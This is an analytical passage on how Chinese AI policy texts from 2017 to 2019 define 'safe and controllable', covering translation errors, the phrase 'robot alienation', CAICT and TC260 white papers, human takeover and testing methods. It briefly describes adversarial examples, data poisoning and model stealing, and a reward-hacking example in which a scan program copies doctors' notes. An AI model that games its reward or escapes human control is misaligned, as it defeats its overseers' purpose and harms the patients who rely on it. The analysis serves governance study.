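Under the Plan, China should have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI by 2020. By 2025 it should have an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies, as well as a capacity for AI *anquan* assessment and *guankong*. The 2030 goals include a more complete legal and ethical system but not this capacity.

DigiChina translates the 2025 target as "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The Chinese word for "control" here, *guankong*, means management by an authority, so the target is mainly about what the state can do, although the English could suggest a technical ability to control AI systems. A government could meet the target with a competent inspectorate and the power to take products off the market. Good inspectors would still need good tests, which depend on engineering.

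The industrial targets for the same year are a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 5 trillion. The safety target has no number, responsible agency or list of products to assess, so officials and critics could disagree about whether it had been met if, for example, one testing centre existed but some products remained untested.

### "Robot alienation"

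The Plan contains an odd phrase, *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化), which both English versions translate as "robot alienation". It occurs once, without explanation, in the section on laws and ethics. There the Plan calls for China to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to do more research on "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision".

*Jiqiren* is the ordinary word for robot. In *yihua*, the first character means different or strange and the second means to change into something. Wei Dai pointed out that Chinese writers typically use *yihua* for Marx's theory of alienation. He searched for the word combined with "robot" and found few results apart from the Plan itself. He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values", meaning goals that differ from what people want. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher,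 passed on a friend's suggestion that the phrase referred to people who feel alienated after losing their jobs to robots.

The explanation about jobs is the least convincing. The plan discusses unemployment in plain words elsewhere, so an obscure term would have been unnecessary. Its remedies for unemployment are also domestic, mainly training schemes, whereas *jiqiren yihua* appears in a sentence about international cooperation.

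There is a stronger case for a Marxian reading, because it follows the word's usual political meaning, but it would be surprising if China's cabinet described a danger that Marx attributed to capitalism as one that China shared with capitalist countries. In Marx's account, workers under capitalism make things that belong to someone else, and these things confront them as an alien power. Chinese scholars have also applied Marx's wider theory to AI. Yuan Wei, writing from the standpoint of historical materialism, argued that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people apply it, and that this depends in the end on a society's mode of production. On that view, the danger lies in who owns the machines and for what purpose.

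"Alienation" can also have a looser social meaning. According to ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China*, a summary of an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, Zhao counted people's alienation from one another among the near-term worries about AI. He listed it separately from unemployment and treated superintelligence as a different, existential risk. In the Plan, however, *yihua* appears next to "robot", and the most natural reading is that the robot itself changes into something alien.

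This favours the idea of machines that turn against human purposes. So does the phrase's appearance alongside "safety supervision", which is a plausible response to robots that no longer do what their makers intended. The Marxian background may also support this reading, because a drafter who had learned about products that come to dominate their producers could have applied the idea literally to robots. Wei Dai's guess is probably the best one available, though "values" may be too specific, since a robot could depart from its purpose without having values.

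Even if the guess is right, it supports few conclusions, because the Plan does not assign the subject to an institute or give it a deadline, and the detailed research lists have no matching topic. Zhao, by contrast, was specific about the machine he feared. One of his proposals was a design that would destroy an AI system if it tried to modify its own programming.

The way the Plan was drafted could also explain how a stray phrase got in. Vice-minister Li Meng described the Plan's origins at a briefing on 21 July 2017 (transcript in 国务院新闻办 [State Council Information Office] 2017). A group of academicians, including Xu Kuangdi, had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the Plan with other bodies, and several hundred experts took part in the studies and the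 drafting. With that many contributors, one person interested in the idea of robots escaping human control might have been enough to get the phrase in.

The term *jiqiren yihua* is modest evidence that someone involved in the drafting had thought about robots that stop serving people, but it does not show that the State Council had a view on the problem.

### Human-level intelligence and general AI

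The 2017 development plan is more ambitious in its research chapter than in its safety passages. The research chapter calls for "hybrid-augmented intelligence" whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The term refers to a combination of people and machines, and the research topics under it include human-in-the-loop systems and cooperation between brains and machines. The comparison with human intelligence therefore applies to the combination. A doctor who outperforms every unaided doctor by working with a diagnostic program would arguably be an example, even if the program could do nothing on its own.

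Other goals in the plan concern machines alone. They include "superhuman" perception, brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning and "intelligence growth", and, by 2025, breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously. The plan sets no date for a machine that matches human ability in all areas.

General AI appears in a box of basic theories. The first item, on "big data intelligence", ends with *shuju qudong de tongyong rengong zhineng shuxue moxing yu lilun* (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论), or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's translation is "data-driven common AI data models and theories". It mistranslates "general" as "common" and "mathematical" as "data", which makes the most ambitious item in the list look like routine work on file formats. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translated both words correctly.

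*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is now the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but it may not have had that meaning in the 2017 Plan. *Tongyong* by itself means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and elsewhere in the Plan it describes chips, software, computing architectures and standards that the military and civilians share. The full phrase can also be read in two ways, as mathematical models of general AI or as general-purpose mathematical models for AI, such as a method that works equally well on images and text.

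A review article from the same year supports the more ambitious meaning. In *Challenges and opportunities*, Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) expected AI based on big data to move from purely data-driven models to learning that combines data with guidance from knowledge. They also expected a move from AI for tasks in a single domain to "strong AI under more general conditions", which learns from experience. "Strong AI" is an old name for machines with something like human intelligence. The Plan's item on big data intelligence begins with methods that combine data and knowledge, in nearly the same Chinese words as the article, and ends with general AI. The resemblance suggests that the item and the article drew on the same ideas.

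Even there, "more general" implies that generality is a matter of degree. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), a draft guide for applicants to the national research programme that grew out of the Plan, uses the phrase in the same way when it invites work on the basic theory of "more general" AI. In 2017 the phrase therefore most likely meant AI that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. That is a step towards AGI, and some of the scientists involved may well have had AGI in mind, but the entry does not commit the State Council to building a machine that can do most of what a person can.

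The 2017 development plan does not link general AI or human-level hybrid intelligence to any risk. This means little in the research boxes, which are lists of topics and include drones and self-driving cars without warnings too. The omission is more significant in the later part on safeguards, which discusses long-term risk but focuses on social ethics, even though the plan's research goals include exceeding human intelligence. By 2022, the applicants' guide listed both generalisation and being "safe and trustworthy" among the bottlenecks that new research should overcome.

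The Plan partly links ability to safety in one place. For advanced machine learning, it calls for AI that is highly explainable and also generalises well, which means applying what it has learned to new cases. Explainability would help people check a powerful system. DigiChina's translation, "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities", makes it sound as though the machine should be good at interpreting things.

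### Translation errors that affect the safety reading

DigiChina published its translation of this very long plan on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the original was released, and invited corrections. The translation's errors are understandable, but several obscure what the drafters were worried about.

The most misleading translation error concerns ethics. The Chinese for "ethics" is *lunli* (伦理), and the word for "theory" is *lilun* (理论), which looks like the same two characters in reverse order. DigiChina's translators confused them in the overview, where AI has an "impact on legal and social theories", and again in the section on public opinion. They translated "social ethics" correctly in the supervision section, but an English reader cannot tell that this long-term priority is a problem the plan had already raised in the overview.

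| Chinese | DigiChina | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 冲击法律与社会伦理 | impact on legal and social theories | shocks to law and social ethics |
| 社会、伦理和法律等挑战 | social, theoretical, and legal challenges | social, ethical and legal challenges |
| 人工智能法律伦理 | AI legal principles | the law and ethics of AI |
| 研发设计人员的道德规范和行为守则 | ethical code of conduct and R&D design | code of ethics and conduct for researchers and designers |
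| 人工智能法律主体 | the main body of AI | the legal subjects of AI |
| 安全检测平台 | security detection platforms | safety testing platforms |
| 通用人工智能数学模型 | common AI data models | mathematical models of general AI |
| 因人工智能失业的人员 | (missing) | people who have lost their jobs because of AI |

Comparing the two English versions helps with about half of these. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translation has "ethics" where DigiChina has "theories", and it correctly applies the code of conduct to designers. Readers still need the Chinese text for the passages on legal subjects, testing platforms and unemployed workers.

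## How did officials and standards bodies use the phrase in 2018 and 2019?

After 2017, "safe and controllable" and its variants spread into speeches, research reports and draft standards. The meaning depended mostly on who was using the phrase. Cybersecurity specialists were thinking of protection against attackers, while scientists who advised the leadership often meant chips whose supply no foreign government could cut off.

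Some officials pursued the aim without using the word "controllable", which does not occur in New America's translation of the action plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December 2017. The plan discusses hacking more than any other danger, especially the hacking of smart cars and smart homes. By 2020, the ministry wanted to have a platform for testing, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, along with the framework of an "AI security prevention and control system" that would control threats rather than AI.

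Elsewhere the ministry treated safety as product quality. It wanted devices that cope better with "complex, unexpected, and extreme conditions", and it set numerical targets for some products. Programs that read medical scans should have a false negative rate below 1 per cent and a false positive rate below 5 per cent. The ministry presented these as industrial targets, but they are arguably the plan's most concrete safety requirements, because a missed tumour is a safety problem for the patient. Another target was for consumer drones to keep out of air traffic control areas automatically, which would build enforcement into the drone rather than leave it to the police.

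### Two lectures in October 2018

According to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, the standing committee of the national legislature heard a lecture on AI on 26 October 2018 by Tan Tieniu, a computer vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) used "controllable" in two ways.

In the part on legislation, he told the legislators that China first had to ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development" if it wanted the benefits. He said that Chinese law and risk management were lagging and called for an open and transparent system of supervision, so control here means control by the government. In the part on industry, he called for an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem. He cited the American ban on sales to ZTE as a lesson about relying on imported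 components, high-end chips and basic software. The risk in that case is losing access to foreign supplies, which better regulation of AI would not prevent.

Tan also put "loss of control over security" first in a list of social problems that AI might cause. The rest of the lecture suggests that he didn't mean runaway machines. He called it a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people, and he thought such ideas were bad for the development of AI. He still called all-round human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described general AI as an inevitable trend that had barely started.

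He knew the Western discussion of AI risk. He cited a February 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI, and the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles from a January 2017 conference. He used the Asilomar principles and the founding of OpenAI as evidence that developed countries took AI law and regulation seriously, although the principles are a voluntary statement and OpenAI is a research organisation.

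The Politburo, made up of about 25 of the Communist Party's top leaders, held its own study session on AI five days after Tan's lecture. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor, gave the talk, and then Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, spoke. In New America's translation of the Xinhua report, Xi called for stronger analysis and prevention of AI's potential risks, for protecting the people's interests and national security, and for ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The English state-media version, dbw.cn's *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), uses "safe" instead of "secure".

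Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, a small change from the 2017 Plan, which applied it to the development of AI and to its applications. That could suggest a property of machines, but he didn't say which risks he meant or who should have control. Control by the government is the most likely meaning, because his sentence comes after a passage on smart cities, public services and policing, and before one on laws and ethics. He discussed supplier independence separately, without the word "controllable", when he said that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

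Even a vague sentence from Xi can matter a great deal. The scholar Yiyi Lu has written that one use of these study sessions is to send signals to lower officials, and a committee that wanted to draft AI safety standards could now cite the general secretary. Both vocabularies reappeared at the Politburo's next study session on AI, in April 2025. Beijing Review reported that Xi repeated "safe, reliable and controllable", this time in connection with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* uses "autonomously controllable" for domestic chips and software.

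### CAICT's six kinds of risk

In its 2018 AI Security White Paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, sorted the dangers of AI into types, which neither Tan nor Xi did. New America published translated excerpts of the paper in February 2019.

| Type of risk | What CAICT included |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses in networks and in the software for building AI; backdoors; malicious uses of AI |
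| Data | Biased training data; tampering; leaks of private data |
| Algorithms | Flawed models; "black box" systems whose decisions people can't explain |
| Information | AI used to spread information; the content that smart products carry |
| Society | Structural unemployment; damage to ethics and morality; physical injury |
| The nation | Risks to the military and the political system, including through public opinion |

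Much of what Western writers on AI accidents worry about would go in the row on algorithms, and the resulting injuries in the row on society. The last row, on the security of the political system, is much further from their concerns, since a well-made program could threaten that security as easily as a faulty one.

CAICT's definition of AI *anquan* covered risks, the use of AI for security, and a management system to control the risks and promote the uses. Its list of uses includes intrusion detection, financial fraud prevention, "information censorship" and public opinion monitoring. Under this definition, a program that got better at finding forbidden posts would improve AI *anquan*, though few English-speaking researchers would call that progress in AI safety.

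CAICT mostly used "controllable" to describe the supply of technology. Its management system included a "controllable ecology", which meant more research on the bottlenecks in China's AI industry. CAICT described the industry as an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations, and wanted "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end a foreign "stranglehold". It used the word once in the regulatory sense, saying the government should keep the effects of new technology on society within a "controllable range". It discussed systems that fail or that nobody can explain in terms of robustness and explainability rather than controllability.

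These categories can be broader than their names suggest. In August 2019 CAICT's security institute published a second white paper, on data security alone. Its section on abnormal data that an AI system meets while running includes a printed pattern that hid people from AI surveillance cameras, which researchers in Leuven had demonstrated that April, and a fatal crash in which Tesla's driver assistance failed to recognise a white lorry against a blue sky. The pattern was designed to fool a machine and the crash was an accident, but CAICT counted both as data security problems because the input was unlike the training data. A Chinese paper with "security" in its title may therefore contain a good deal about accidents.

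### Hawking, Musk and general AI

The 2018 white paper introduced its definition of AI *anquan* with a short history, from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to 2017, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk took part in the release of the Asilomar Principles. CAICT described how to make AI more secure and ethical as a long-term question. It attributed the present risks to the immaturity of the technology and the possibility that people could use it maliciously.

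CAICT's recommendations on ethics include three that have counterparts in the Asilomar list: making AI more consistent with human values, avoiding an arms race between countries, and sharing the prosperity that AI creates.

CAICT did not adopt Hawking's best-known worry, that very advanced AI could end the human race. None of its six types of risk concerns a machine more capable than people. Its reasoning implies almost the opposite, since AI that is risky because it is immature should become safer as it progresses. CAICT accordingly called for international research to make AI's decisions more robust and secure, and in the same sentence to promote a move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence".

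This argument has some merit, but only for failures that come from a lack of ability. A system with a broader understanding of the world would be less likely to miss a lorry because of the colour of the sky. If a system has the wrong goal, however, more ability makes it better at pursuing that goal.

### Decisions without a controller

Another Chinese paper had come closer to that problem a few months earlier. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), also under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI standards on 24 January 2018, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. More than 30 organisations worked on it. In New America's translation, its section on safety begins with AI's ability to act and correct itself without human intervention. The section says that a running system can make decisions without further instructions from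 a controller, and that even its designers may be unable to predict the consequences.

The drafters then compared AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs expensive infrastructure, whereas anyone with the right skills can build an AI product anywhere, and its spread is hard to track. The drafters concluded that traditional means of regulatory control would not work. They proposed instead making sure that the design goals of AI agree with the interests, ethics and morals of most people, so that a system makes "relatively safe decisions" even in unfamiliar circumstances.

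This is close to what English-speaking researchers call alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. The proposal has obvious gaps, since it does not explain how to check a system's goals or what to do when people disagree about morals. Still, it comes closer than any of the other papers from 2018 and 2019 to the idea that a working machine might do the wrong thing on its own, with no hacker or foreign supplier involved.

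Around the start of June 2019, the AI industry alliance released a draft "joint pledge" for companies, universities and research institutes. Article 5, titled "Secure/safe and controllable" in New America's translation, covers a system's whole life cycle. Signatories would assess risks and keep improving a system's robustness and resistance to tampering. They would also ensure that humans can supervise the system and promptly take over, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control".

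Article 5 requires human command, two years before the expert committee wrote a right to halt AI systems into its norms. The driverless taxi with no brake pedal and nobody watching it remotely would fail Article 5, no matter how well it had done in road tests. The article does not specify who should be able to take over, so a passenger, a company employee or a police officer might all qualify. "Loss of system control" can also involve a machine that is not very capable.

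Article 1 is broader and commits signatories to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The alliance may have meant jobs, or machines displacing people in some larger way. The rest of the article, on freedom and dignity, fits either reading. Under Article 11, signatories would make principles such as controllability easier to measure. The draft has no penalties, and the alliance was still asking for comments on it.

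### TC260 and the attackers

The most technical treatment came in October 2019 from TC260, the national committee for information security standards. Twenty-nine organisations contributed, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. The preface to TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) begins with Xi's remarks to the Politburo, but the analysis begins with attackers. They have four main methods:

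- **Adversarial examples.** The attacker makes a small change to an input so that the system confidently gives a wrong answer. Researchers altered a stop sign slightly, for instance, and a detection system took it for a speed limit sign.
- **Data poisoning.** The attacker slips bad examples into the training data. This works best on systems that keep learning or that their owners retrain regularly, such as spam filters.
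- **Model stealing.** The attacker sends a system many queries and trains a copy on its answers, or works backwards to recover its settings and training data.
- **Attacks on the underlying computer system.** These include overloading it, leaking its data and hijacking the program that runs the model.

The committee then gave a longer list of "hidden dangers" in five groups: algorithms and models, data and privacy, infrastructure, applications, and abuse. Many of these can arise without an attacker. For example, ordinary changes in lighting or camera angle can cause a vision system to make mistakes. More accurate models also tend to be less robust, and the committee cited research in which robustness had a linear relationship with the logarithm of the error rate. Under infrastructure, the committee noted that some systems have too many possible states for anyone to test, and that a system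 that keeps learning after release may become hard to predict.

The most alarming passage is about weapons that choose and kill people by themselves, which the committee called a grave threat to personal safety and freedom. It attributed the danger to people building such weapons without restrictions, not to machines escaping their owners' control.

#### How TC260 defined AI security

The committee named eight attributes of AI security: confidentiality, integrity, availability, controllability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. It defined controllability as the ability to control AI "assets", such as data and models, to prevent intentional or unintentional abuse of AI. This includes being able to test a system and predict what it will do. Testing and prediction resemble controllability in engineering, but preventing abuse is about keeping AI away from people who might misuse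 it. If a stalker got hold of a face recognition model, for example, that would be a failure of controllability even if the model worked perfectly.

A page later, the committee says that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity" and gives a formal definition adapted from China's Cybersecurity Law. AI security means taking measures against attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, so that an AI system runs stably and reliably. The definition then lists the attributes that these measures should guarantee, but includes only seven of the eight. It omits controllability, even though it was supposed to put Xi's sentence into practice and "controllable" is one of the three adjectives in that sentence. The omission may be a slip, or the drafters may have thought that "illegal use" covered controllability.

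The definition mentions accidents, so it is broader than "part of cybersecurity" suggests, and the committee's account of robustness includes minimising "unintentional and accidental injuries". The definition does not address a system's goals. The committee listed the Asilomar Principles among ethical guidelines from around the world, and its summary of them includes "human control" and "non-subversion", but it made neither a security attribute. It defined general AI as self-aware AI at the human level and thought that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, would not lead to it. Parts of this discussion match Tan's lecture almost word for word, including a comparison with the human brain. Like Tan, the committee treated general AI as a distant research goal and did not connect it with any particular risk.

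#### From attacks to tests

An appendix describes Baidu's AdvBox software, which generates adversarial examples and runs them against a model to see how often it fails. If the model does badly, engineers can add such examples to its training data. AdvBox can also screen inputs while a system is in use. It makes altered copies of an input, measures how much the model's answers differ, and rejects the input if the difference is above a set threshold. The idea is that a model should still recognize a normal photograph of a stop sign after a little processing, whereas an adversarial image is carefully tuned and more likely to stop working. Baidu acknowledged that tests on a limited number of samples can't cover every case, so it was also working on mathematical proofs of robustness.

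TC260 reported that China had no security standards in force for AI itself, only for related matters such as fingerprint and iris recognition. It proposed tests for models, for whole systems and for the risks of particular applications. It wanted to deal first with products including smart speakers, customer service programs and smart door locks. Work on a standard for the locks had already begun, partly because people had found they could attack them with a Tesla coil, a device that produces high-voltage electrical discharges.

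These were reasonable priorities for a committee of security specialists, since the products were already in people's homes. The committee wanted standards work to put urgent needs first and be "driven by security incidents". That approach suits door locks, because a manufacturer can fix the next model after a burglary, but it is a poor way to prepare for a danger that has not yet occurred, or one too serious to leave until after the first incident. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending a catalogue of highly dangerous AI risks and an early warning system.

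### Did the meaning narrow?

In the January 2018 paper on standards, safety included the goals of machines that act without a controller, but in the October 2019 paper it was a branch of cybersecurity. Most of the difference is explained by the second paper coming from a committee responsible for information security. CESI is unlikely to have simply changed its mind, since it published the first paper and heads the list of contributors to the second. A steady narrowing of the meaning also doesn't fit with the alliance's draft pledge, which appeared between the two papers and included a demand for human takeover.

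| Text | Main danger | Who should control what |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry, December 2017 | Hackers and unreliable products | Government and companies, over security threats |
| CESI, January 2018 | Decisions that nobody foresaw | Designers and regulators, over the goals of AI systems |
| CAICT, 2018 | Six types, from hacking to political instability | China, over chips and other key technology; government, over the effects on society |
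| Tan, October 2018 | Social harm; loss of foreign supplies | Government, over AI's development; China, over its technology |
| Xi, October 2018 | "Potential risks" | Not stated |
| Joint pledge, mid-2019 | Loss of system control | People, over a running system |
| TC260, October 2019 | Attacks, abuse and faults | Not stated, but presumably owners, over data and models |

The meaning therefore varied with the issuer and, in the longer texts, from one passage to the next. English translations make the contrast between the two standards papers look sharper than it was, because the translators rendered the same word, *anquan*, differently. The translators of the January 2018 paper used "safety" in the heading of its main section on the subject, while the translator of the TC260 paper used "security" by default.

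## What do the June 2019 Governance Principles ask of AI systems?

The Governance Principles are about two pages long, and the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee made them its main task for 2019. The committee was formed only in February or March, so the work took less than five months. In its release notice, the committee says it collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and consulted various parties, and it claims a broad consensus. The notice includes no figures for the suggestions and no examples of changes, so it is hard to judge how much outsiders influenced the text.

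The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Most of them concern the "development" of AI or the people involved in it. The fifth, on safety and controllability, is the only one that begins with "AI systems". It applies *kekong* ("controllable") to the systems themselves, whereas the 2017 Plan had used the word only for AI's development and applications.

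### Eight properties and how to check them

The fifth principle has two sentences in Chinese. The first states that AI systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness. The committee did not define these terms, so the table gives their usual engineering meanings and applies them to a hypothetical hospital program that looks for tumours in chest scans.

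| Property | Usual meaning | A check on the scan program |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can find out how the makers built the system and what its limits are | Ask for the maker's documents on training data and known weaknesses, and look for gaps |
| Explainability | People can understand why the system gave a particular result | Have the program mark the area behind a warning, then cover that area and see whether the warning disappears |
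| Reliability | The system keeps doing its job correctly in normal use | Run it on several thousand scans with known diagnoses, and repeat the test every few months |
| Controllability | Developers and operators can predict, adjust and stop the system | Change the warning threshold, go back to an older version, switch the program off, and confirm that each step works |
| Auditability | An outsider can examine the system and its records afterwards | Give an independent team last year's records and ask it to reproduce a sample of the results |
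| Supervisability | Someone can watch the system in use and step in | Feed it a batch of faulty scans in a drill and time how long the staff take to notice |
| Traceability | People can follow a result back to its causes | Start from one missed tumour and identify the software version, the training data and whoever approved the release |
| Trustworthiness | People have good reason to rely on the system | No separate test; it depends on the other properties |

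A program can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a company could make its neural network very transparent by publishing every number inside it, and still not know why the program flagged a harmless shadow.

"Controllability" most likely has its engineering sense here, given the words around it. The committee did not require that a person be able to overrule or stop a system, although the industry alliance had included human takeover in its draft pledge 17 days earlier. In its 2021 norms, the committee added both a right to halt AI systems and a demand that AI "always" remain under human control. Xi Jinping made that demand in the same Chinese words in a July 2026 speech, which Xinhua quoted in a commentary on keeping AI "safe and controllable".

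The official English version of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) changes the meaning slightly. In English, improvements in the first four properties should make systems "more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor", while in Chinese, auditability is a condition that a system should eventually reach. The English requirement is weaker, because a system can become easier to audit and still be nearly impossible to audit. The English is stronger in the next sentence, where safety "should be ensured", while the Chinese calls only for paying close attention to it.

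### What "continuously" and "gradually" leave out

The Governance Principles set no numerical thresholds for any of the eight properties. Suppose the scan program missed 12 per cent of tumours last year and misses 11 per cent this year. Its maker has improved its reliability, as the principle requires, but the program still falls far short of the industry ministry's action plan of December 2017, which set a target false negative rate of below 1 per cent for such programs.

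The principles also set no deadlines. "Continuously improve" describes a process without an end. "Gradually achieve" implies an end, but gives no date by which a company should, for example, keep proper audit records.

It is also unclear who has to act. The grammatical subject of the opening sentence is "AI systems", which cannot have duties, and the next sentence has no subject, as is common in Chinese official prose. If the scan program's records are useless, the maker and the hospital could each say that record-keeping was the other's job. The sixth principle calls for an accountability mechanism to clarify the responsibilities of developers, users and *shouyongzhe* (受用者), the people on the receiving end, here patients. This would help, but somebody would first have to set up the mechanism. Liu reported at the time that Zeng Yi, a committee member, expected "more concrete ways" of carrying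 out the principles to appear in the AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai.

The Governance Principles also give no guidance on which property should come first when two conflict. Developers have to improve both explainability and reliability "continuously". Replacing the scan program's neural network with a short list of rules would make the program much easier to explain, but the program might then miss more tumours.

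The committee used firmer language elsewhere in the document, so the softer verbs in the fifth principle were probably deliberate. It wanted to prohibit abuse and malicious use of AI, opposed any theft of personal information, and called for eliminating bias and discrimination, though the English version adds "as much as possible" to the demand about bias.

The lack of strict requirements has a reasonable defence. In 2019 nobody could fully explain the decisions of a large neural network, so a strict explainability requirement would have ruled out many products already on sale, or companies would have ignored it. Li Renhan, another committee member, told Zhang that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that supervision should leave room for exploration and growth. But this defence works better for explainability than for traceability. Software companies had kept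 records of versions and changes for decades, so the committee could have required such records immediately.

Article 12 of the 2021 norms by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee repeats all eight properties from the 2019 Principles and adds that systems should become verifiable and predictable, again "gradually". It does specify that this applies during the design, implementation and use of algorithms.

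### Interference is broader than tampering

The second sentence of the fifth principle calls for better robustness and better *kangganraoxing* (抗干扰性). *Kang* means "resist" and *ganrao* means "interfere with" or "disturb", so the term means resistance to interference. DigiChina's translation, which New America published, uses "tamper-resistance".

Tampering is deliberate, whereas interference can also be accidental. For the scan program, accidental interference could be the blur when a patient coughs or the bright streaks around a metal implant. If a criminal makes small changes to hide a tumour, that is both interference and tampering.

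The fourth principle uses the word *cuangai* (篡改), "tampering", for altering personal data. The fifth uses a different word, which suggests that the committee was not thinking only of attackers. The official English translation, "anti-interference performance", is clumsy but more accurate than DigiChina's. Someone who read only DigiChina's version could easily think this part of the principle was about security against intruders, when it also covers ordinary disturbances.

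Robustness overlaps with resistance to interference but is broader. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly darker images, a program that is not robust may start making mistakes even though nothing has interfered with the images. A tester could check for both problems by comparing the program's error rates on clean scans, scans with increasing blur and noise, and scans from machines that are new to the program.

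### A target without its date

The fifth principle ends with a call to form AI *anquan* assessment and *guankong* capabilities. The committee copied all 15 Chinese characters (形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力) from the 2017 Plan's target for 2025 but left out the year.

The State Council had also told officials to break down the Plan's tasks, name the units responsible and draw up schedules, but none of this is in the principles. The committee may have seen no need to repeat it, since the Plan was still in force. However, the principles address everyone involved in AI development, whereas the Plan instructs ministries and provinces. The maker of the scan program could reasonably take the phrase as advice to test its own product, but *guankong* is a job for an authority, not a company. The fifth principle therefore moves from engineering controllability to the reach of regulation without marking the change.

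### The methods available in 2020

To assess AI systems, an authority would have needed ways to measure these properties. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveys possible methods. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, was the only one of the three on the committee.

Their survey is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared more than two years before ChatGPT and describes deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, as far from useful outside games. Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train commercial models. But the survey is good evidence of what someone close to the drafting thought was possible. The three researchers judged that the methods were "not yet mature enough for widespread commercial adoption", which fits the principle's cautious verbs.

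**Federated learning** is mostly a method for protecting privacy, the subject of the fourth principle. Several hospitals can use it to train one scan program without pooling their patients' images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends the changes in the model to a coordinator, who combines them and returns an improved version. Wu, Huang and Gong distinguished three forms:

- *Horizontal*: the participants have the same kind of data on different people, like the hospitals.
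- *Vertical*: they have different data on the same people, like a bank and an online shop with the same customers.
- *Transfer*: neither the people nor the kinds of data match well.

The Chinese online bank WeBank had released open-source software for the purpose. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct private data from the changes that participants send, so the survey's assessment of the method is rather optimistic.

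**Explainable AI** is a group of methods for showing why a model produced an answer. LIME, one of the methods in the survey, approximates a complicated model with a simple one. For a chest scan, LIME would hide different parts of the image, record how the program's answer changed, and fit a simple formula that gives each part a weight. A doctor could then see whether the program's answer depended on a spot in the left lung or, alarmingly, on a hospital label in the corner. Because the formula is only an approximation, the explanation can be wrong about the original model.

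The survey discusses explanation together with provenance, which means keeping records of the data, model and steps behind a decision. Provenance would directly support traceability, but Wu and his colleagues found that few researchers had worked on it for AI.

One of the two main forms of safety testing was adversarial testing, which uses deliberately altered inputs, as in Baidu's AdvBox software. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba had built DEEPSEC, a platform for adversarial testing with more than a dozen methods of attack and defence.

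The other form, formal verification, tries to prove mathematically that no small change will fool the system. A proof might show that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent could turn a tumour warning on a particular scan into an all-clear. Checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Some verification programs give definite answers but work only on small networks, while others handle larger networks but raise false alarms. The survey concluded that no mature method worked for modern deep learning systems.

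The survey's introduction explains why safety matters by describing a fatal crash in China in which Tesla's driver assistance failed to recognise a road sweeper. Its section on testing mostly covers attacks by hackers. A model that a hacker can easily fool may also be unreliable in ordinary use, but passing a test against known attacks would not show that a car could recognise every road sweeper.

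**Ethical evaluation** meant, first of all, measuring fairness. Engineers can withhold a patient's sex from the scan program, compare its error rates for men and women, check that similar patients get similar results, or ask whether a result would have changed if the patient were the other sex. The survey found no agreement on which definition of fairness was best, and some definitions are incompatible. This makes it hard to say when a developer has "eliminated" bias, as the second principle requires.

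Wu, Huang and Gong also discussed teaching machines moral rules by building human values into the rewards they learn from, an idea taken partly from a survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They warned of reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a program that reads medical scans and is rewarded for agreeing with doctors might learn to copy the notes that doctors had left on the images.

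The survey has sections on privacy, safety and robustness, transparency and accountability, and fairness, but none on controllability, even though "controllable" is in the title of the fifth principle. Tests and monitoring help people control a system, and the researchers recommended constant checks on systems in use, but they did not describe how to measure whether an operator can correct or stop one.

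CAICT wrote in a January 2026 report that AI safety was harder to test and assess than traditional network and data security, and that defences were still at an exploratory stage.

### Risks from "more advanced" AI

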